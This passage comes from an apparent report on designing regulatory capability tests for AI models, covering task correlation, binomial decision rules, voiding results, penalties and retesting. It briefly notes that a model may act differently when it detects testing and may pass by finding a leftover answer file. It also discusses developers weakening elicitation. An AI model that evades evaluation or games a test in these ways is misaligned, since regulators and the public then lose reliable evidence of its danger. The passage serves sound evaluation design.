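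That is the closest match to a test in which nearly every attempt fails, so 0.3 is defensible. But it comes from one model and 26 questions, and if the regulator assumed 0.75 instead, the 60-task test couldn't meet the 2% margin even with a perfect result. A small pilot with easier tasks or earlier models would help estimate the correlation. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two or three runs on half the problems predicted the correlation on the other half to within about 0.1 on average.

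#### Tasks that are too similar

Tasks can also resemble each other. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied maths problems built from templates by changing only details such as names and numbers. A model's score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten. Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74 between problems from the same template. At that correlation, 60 tasks made from six templates would provide only about as much information as eight independent tasks.

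Programming tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04, so sharing a source isn't always a serious problem. Qiu could also use results from ten earlier AI systems to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one, usually to within a few percent. A regulator could therefore estimate the loss before the test, but the easiest precaution is to take one task from each source.

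#### The decision rule

Bowyer and colleagues point out that the usual formula for a margin of error gives zero when a model fails every question, as if the result were certain. Resampling the results has the same problem, because any resample of 60 failed tasks also contains no successes. The rule should instead specify an exact binomial limit, adjusted for the effective number of attempts.

With 60 tasks and a 2% margin, a single success by the model would make the developer fail the test. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% would pass about two times in three. With 120 tasks and ten attempts at each, the developer could pass with up to seven successes in 1,200 attempts, and the same model would pass over 90% of the time.

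### Agreeing the protocol and voiding a result

NAAIMES recommends reviewing and approving the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before evaluators get access to the model. For the water-plant test, the protocol would fix the model version, tools, computing budget, assumed correlation and definition of success. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report what result would prove their conclusion wrong, whether they specified that result in advance, and how long they had to study the results before release.

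Some events should void a passing result:

- The developer saw the tasks beforehand, or ran attempts that it didn't report.
- The released model differs from the tested one in a way that the protocol didn't allow.
- The setup missed its minimum score on the easier tasks.
- Too many attempts failed because of refusals, broken tools or a faulty copy of the model.

The last condition matters because a technical fault can look like a lack of ability. Suppose a broken tool ruins every attempt at 18 of the 60 tasks. The remaining 420 attempts provide as much information as about 114 independent ones, so the upper limit rises to 2.6% and the developer no longer passes. Evaluators have to read transcripts to find such faults. They should also check successes, because a model may have found an answer file left in the test environment.

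### Would the test deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous?

At $8,000 each, 600 attempts cost $4.8 million, or about $5 million with some staff time. If release would earn $5 billion, the cost/profit rule implies that the cost of the test alone deters a developer that knows its model is dangerous only if the chance of wrongful clearance is below 0.1%. But the decision rule allows a model exactly at the 2% margin to pass up to 5% of the time. A 5% chance of earning $5 billion is worth $250 million, 50 times the cost of the test.

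Clearly dangerous models rarely pass a properly run test by luck. A model that succeeds in more than about 4.2% of attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of failing all 162 effective attempts. But a developer can also try to get a dangerous model through by weakening the elicitation. If a weakened setup has a one-in-five chance of getting past the evaluators, applying is worth $1 billion to the developer on average.

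A penalty can make up the difference if someone later discovers the danger. To deter the developer, it has to satisfy:

chance of being caught × penalty > earnings from release − cost of test ÷ chance of wrongful clearance

| Chance of wrongful clearance | Penalty needed if half of wrongful clearances come to light |
|---|---|
| 20% | $9.95 billion |
| 5% | $9.8 billion |
| 1% | $9 billion |
| 0.2% | $5 billion |
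| 0.1% | None |

The penalty needed to deter the developer hardly falls until wrongful clearance becomes very rare, because the test costs so little compared with the earnings. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would reach $9.8 billion only for a company with turnover of about $327 billion. The regulator could also reduce the developer's earnings by withdrawing the model quickly. If the $5 billion came in evenly over a year and the regulator withdrew the model after three months, the developer would earn $1.25 billion, and the highest chance of wrongful clearance that would still deter it would rise to 0.4%.

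Regulators are unlikely to impose penalties this large, so they should also control the design of the test. If outside evaluators choose the tasks, set up the tools and run the attempts, the developer has fewer ways to weaken the test. Cutting the chance of wrongful clearance from 20% to 1% wouldn't remove the incentive to gamble, but it would stop 19 of every 20 dangerous models that would otherwise be cleared. A stricter significance level would do much less, because it only reduces the chance that a dangerous model passes by luck.

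### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

#### Attackers choose their own tasks

A drug trial enrols patients from a population that doctors can describe, but nobody has a list of all possible attacks from which to draw 60 at random, and attackers look for attacks that work. The 1.9% limit therefore applies only to tasks like those in the bank. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about a Meta model, acknowledges that its chemical and biological tests don't cover every capability that could help someone in practice.

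A larger sample from the same bank doesn't solve this. The regulator can pay outside experts to look for attacks the bank misses, and add what they find. In *Safety Cases*, the inability argument depends on these experts being about as good as real attackers at finding strategies. A safety margin also helps, because a model that fails even at single steps of an attack is less likely to manage a whole attack that nobody thought to test.

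A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so even a well-run test is imperfect evidence of what it would do in use.

#### The model can become more capable after release

A drug's chemistry doesn't change after approval, but people keep finding better ways to use a model, and computing gets cheaper. Suppose $8,000 buys 10 million tokens today and the price halves every six months. In about nine and a half months, the same money would buy 30 million tokens, enough to complete AISI's 20-hour attack, so a clearance based on 10 million tokens would be out of date.

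An expiry date limits this problem. For a six-month clearance, the developer could test with $16,000 of computing per attempt to allow for six months of falling prices. That would raise the computing cost of the test to $9.6 million, which is small compared with $5 billion in earnings. The regulator should also require an early retest if someone publishes a technique that clearly raises scores on the easier tasks, if the developer gives the model new tools, or if someone uses the model in a real attack.

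Expiry doesn't work for a model whose weights are public. At the same rate of falling prices, a test meant to cover five years would need about 1,000 times today's computing budget, bringing the cost of the 600 attempts to $4.9 billion. A developer that wants to publish weights would need a much larger safety margin, such as the model failing at tasks far easier than a real attack.

#### Versions change every month

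Repeating the full test for every monthly update would be expensive, and most updates don't add a dangerous capability. A new version counts as "similarly safe" under the EU code only if it scores no higher than a safe reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

If each version could score one point higher than the last, the twelfth could score 12 points above the version that passed the full test. The code largely prevents this accumulation by requiring the reference model to have gone through the full assessment itself, with an exception for models released before the code.

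A short benchmark can also miss a real improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in score from 40% to 45%, a regulator would need about 1,200 independent questions for each version, or fewer if both versions answered the same questions. If the benchmark is smaller, the regulator should require a full retest unless the results can rule out a rise of five percentage points.

If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the code gives the developer six months to find another one or complete the full assessment of the newer model. A developer that releases a version every month could release six more in that time. A regulator using the water-plant standard should suspend any clearance that relied on a reference model's earlier result as soon as that model fails a retest.
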